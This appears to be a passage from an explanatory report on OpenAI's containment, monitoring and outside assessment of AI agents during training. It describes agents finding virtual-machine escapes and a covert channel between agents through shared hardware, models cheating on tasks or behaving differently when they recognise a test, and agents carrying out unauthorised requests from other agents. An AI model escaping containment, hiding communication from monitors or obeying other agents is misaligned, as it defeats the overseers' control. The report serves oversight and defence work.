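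OpenAI tested the new environment by having teams of its most capable agents attack it. According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The agents also found previously unknown vulnerabilities, ways out of virtual machines, and a covert channel between agents through shared hardware. OpenAI says it used these findings to strengthen its defences and contributed fixes to open-source software.

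The escapes matter beyond OpenAI because a virtual machine is the strongest barrier most firms would put around an agent. Sandboxes that share the machine's kernel may be more exposed. OpenAI says an unreleased model produced 948 working exploits for a common version of Linux, at an average cost of about $1,280 each (The Indian Express, *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws*). Each exploit would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI concludes that a well-resourced attacker with a limited account on an unpatched system should count as having full control of it.

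An outside group would have to confirm these figures. They also count exploits that work from an ordinary user account. Far fewer could work from inside a good sandbox, because a seccomp filter may block the system calls they need. Even so, a firm that keeps C in a sandbox on a shared kernel has a strong reason to install updates quickly.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the July incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter around the whole cluster, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. The August version of this monitoring already added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

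Much of this doesn't transfer to agents at work. C could edit the payroll code without internet access, but B needs it because its job is to search the web. OpenAI accepts the same limit. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, then more on the model's own training and on controls in the surrounding system as the model gains wider access.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

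A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines that build towards safety cases for training, with measures in three areas. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them:

- For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on tasks, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
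- For containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service that a model can reach during training.
- For monitoring, developers should keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and connect urgent alerts to an automatic pause.

The automatic pause directly addresses the failure of 20 September. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions, not the use of finished models. OpenAI called rigorous safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they are harder to make for AI than for aircraft, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

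When a developer both writes and judges its own safety case, outsiders must take the evidence on trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained that a company can run thousands of agents with no licence or outside oversight. In November, OpenAI signed assessment agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these firms can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

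The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

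These terms are still much broader than those for the July investigation, which covered one week. They should let assessors examine ordinary runs as well as failures, and assessors need both to estimate a rate.

OpenAI has also begun to test for the behaviour that made the July attack possible. Its tests of GPT-6.2, described in *How we measure alignment*, include whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI warns in the same post that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests may still be useful for comparing models even where the rates they measure differ from those in real use.
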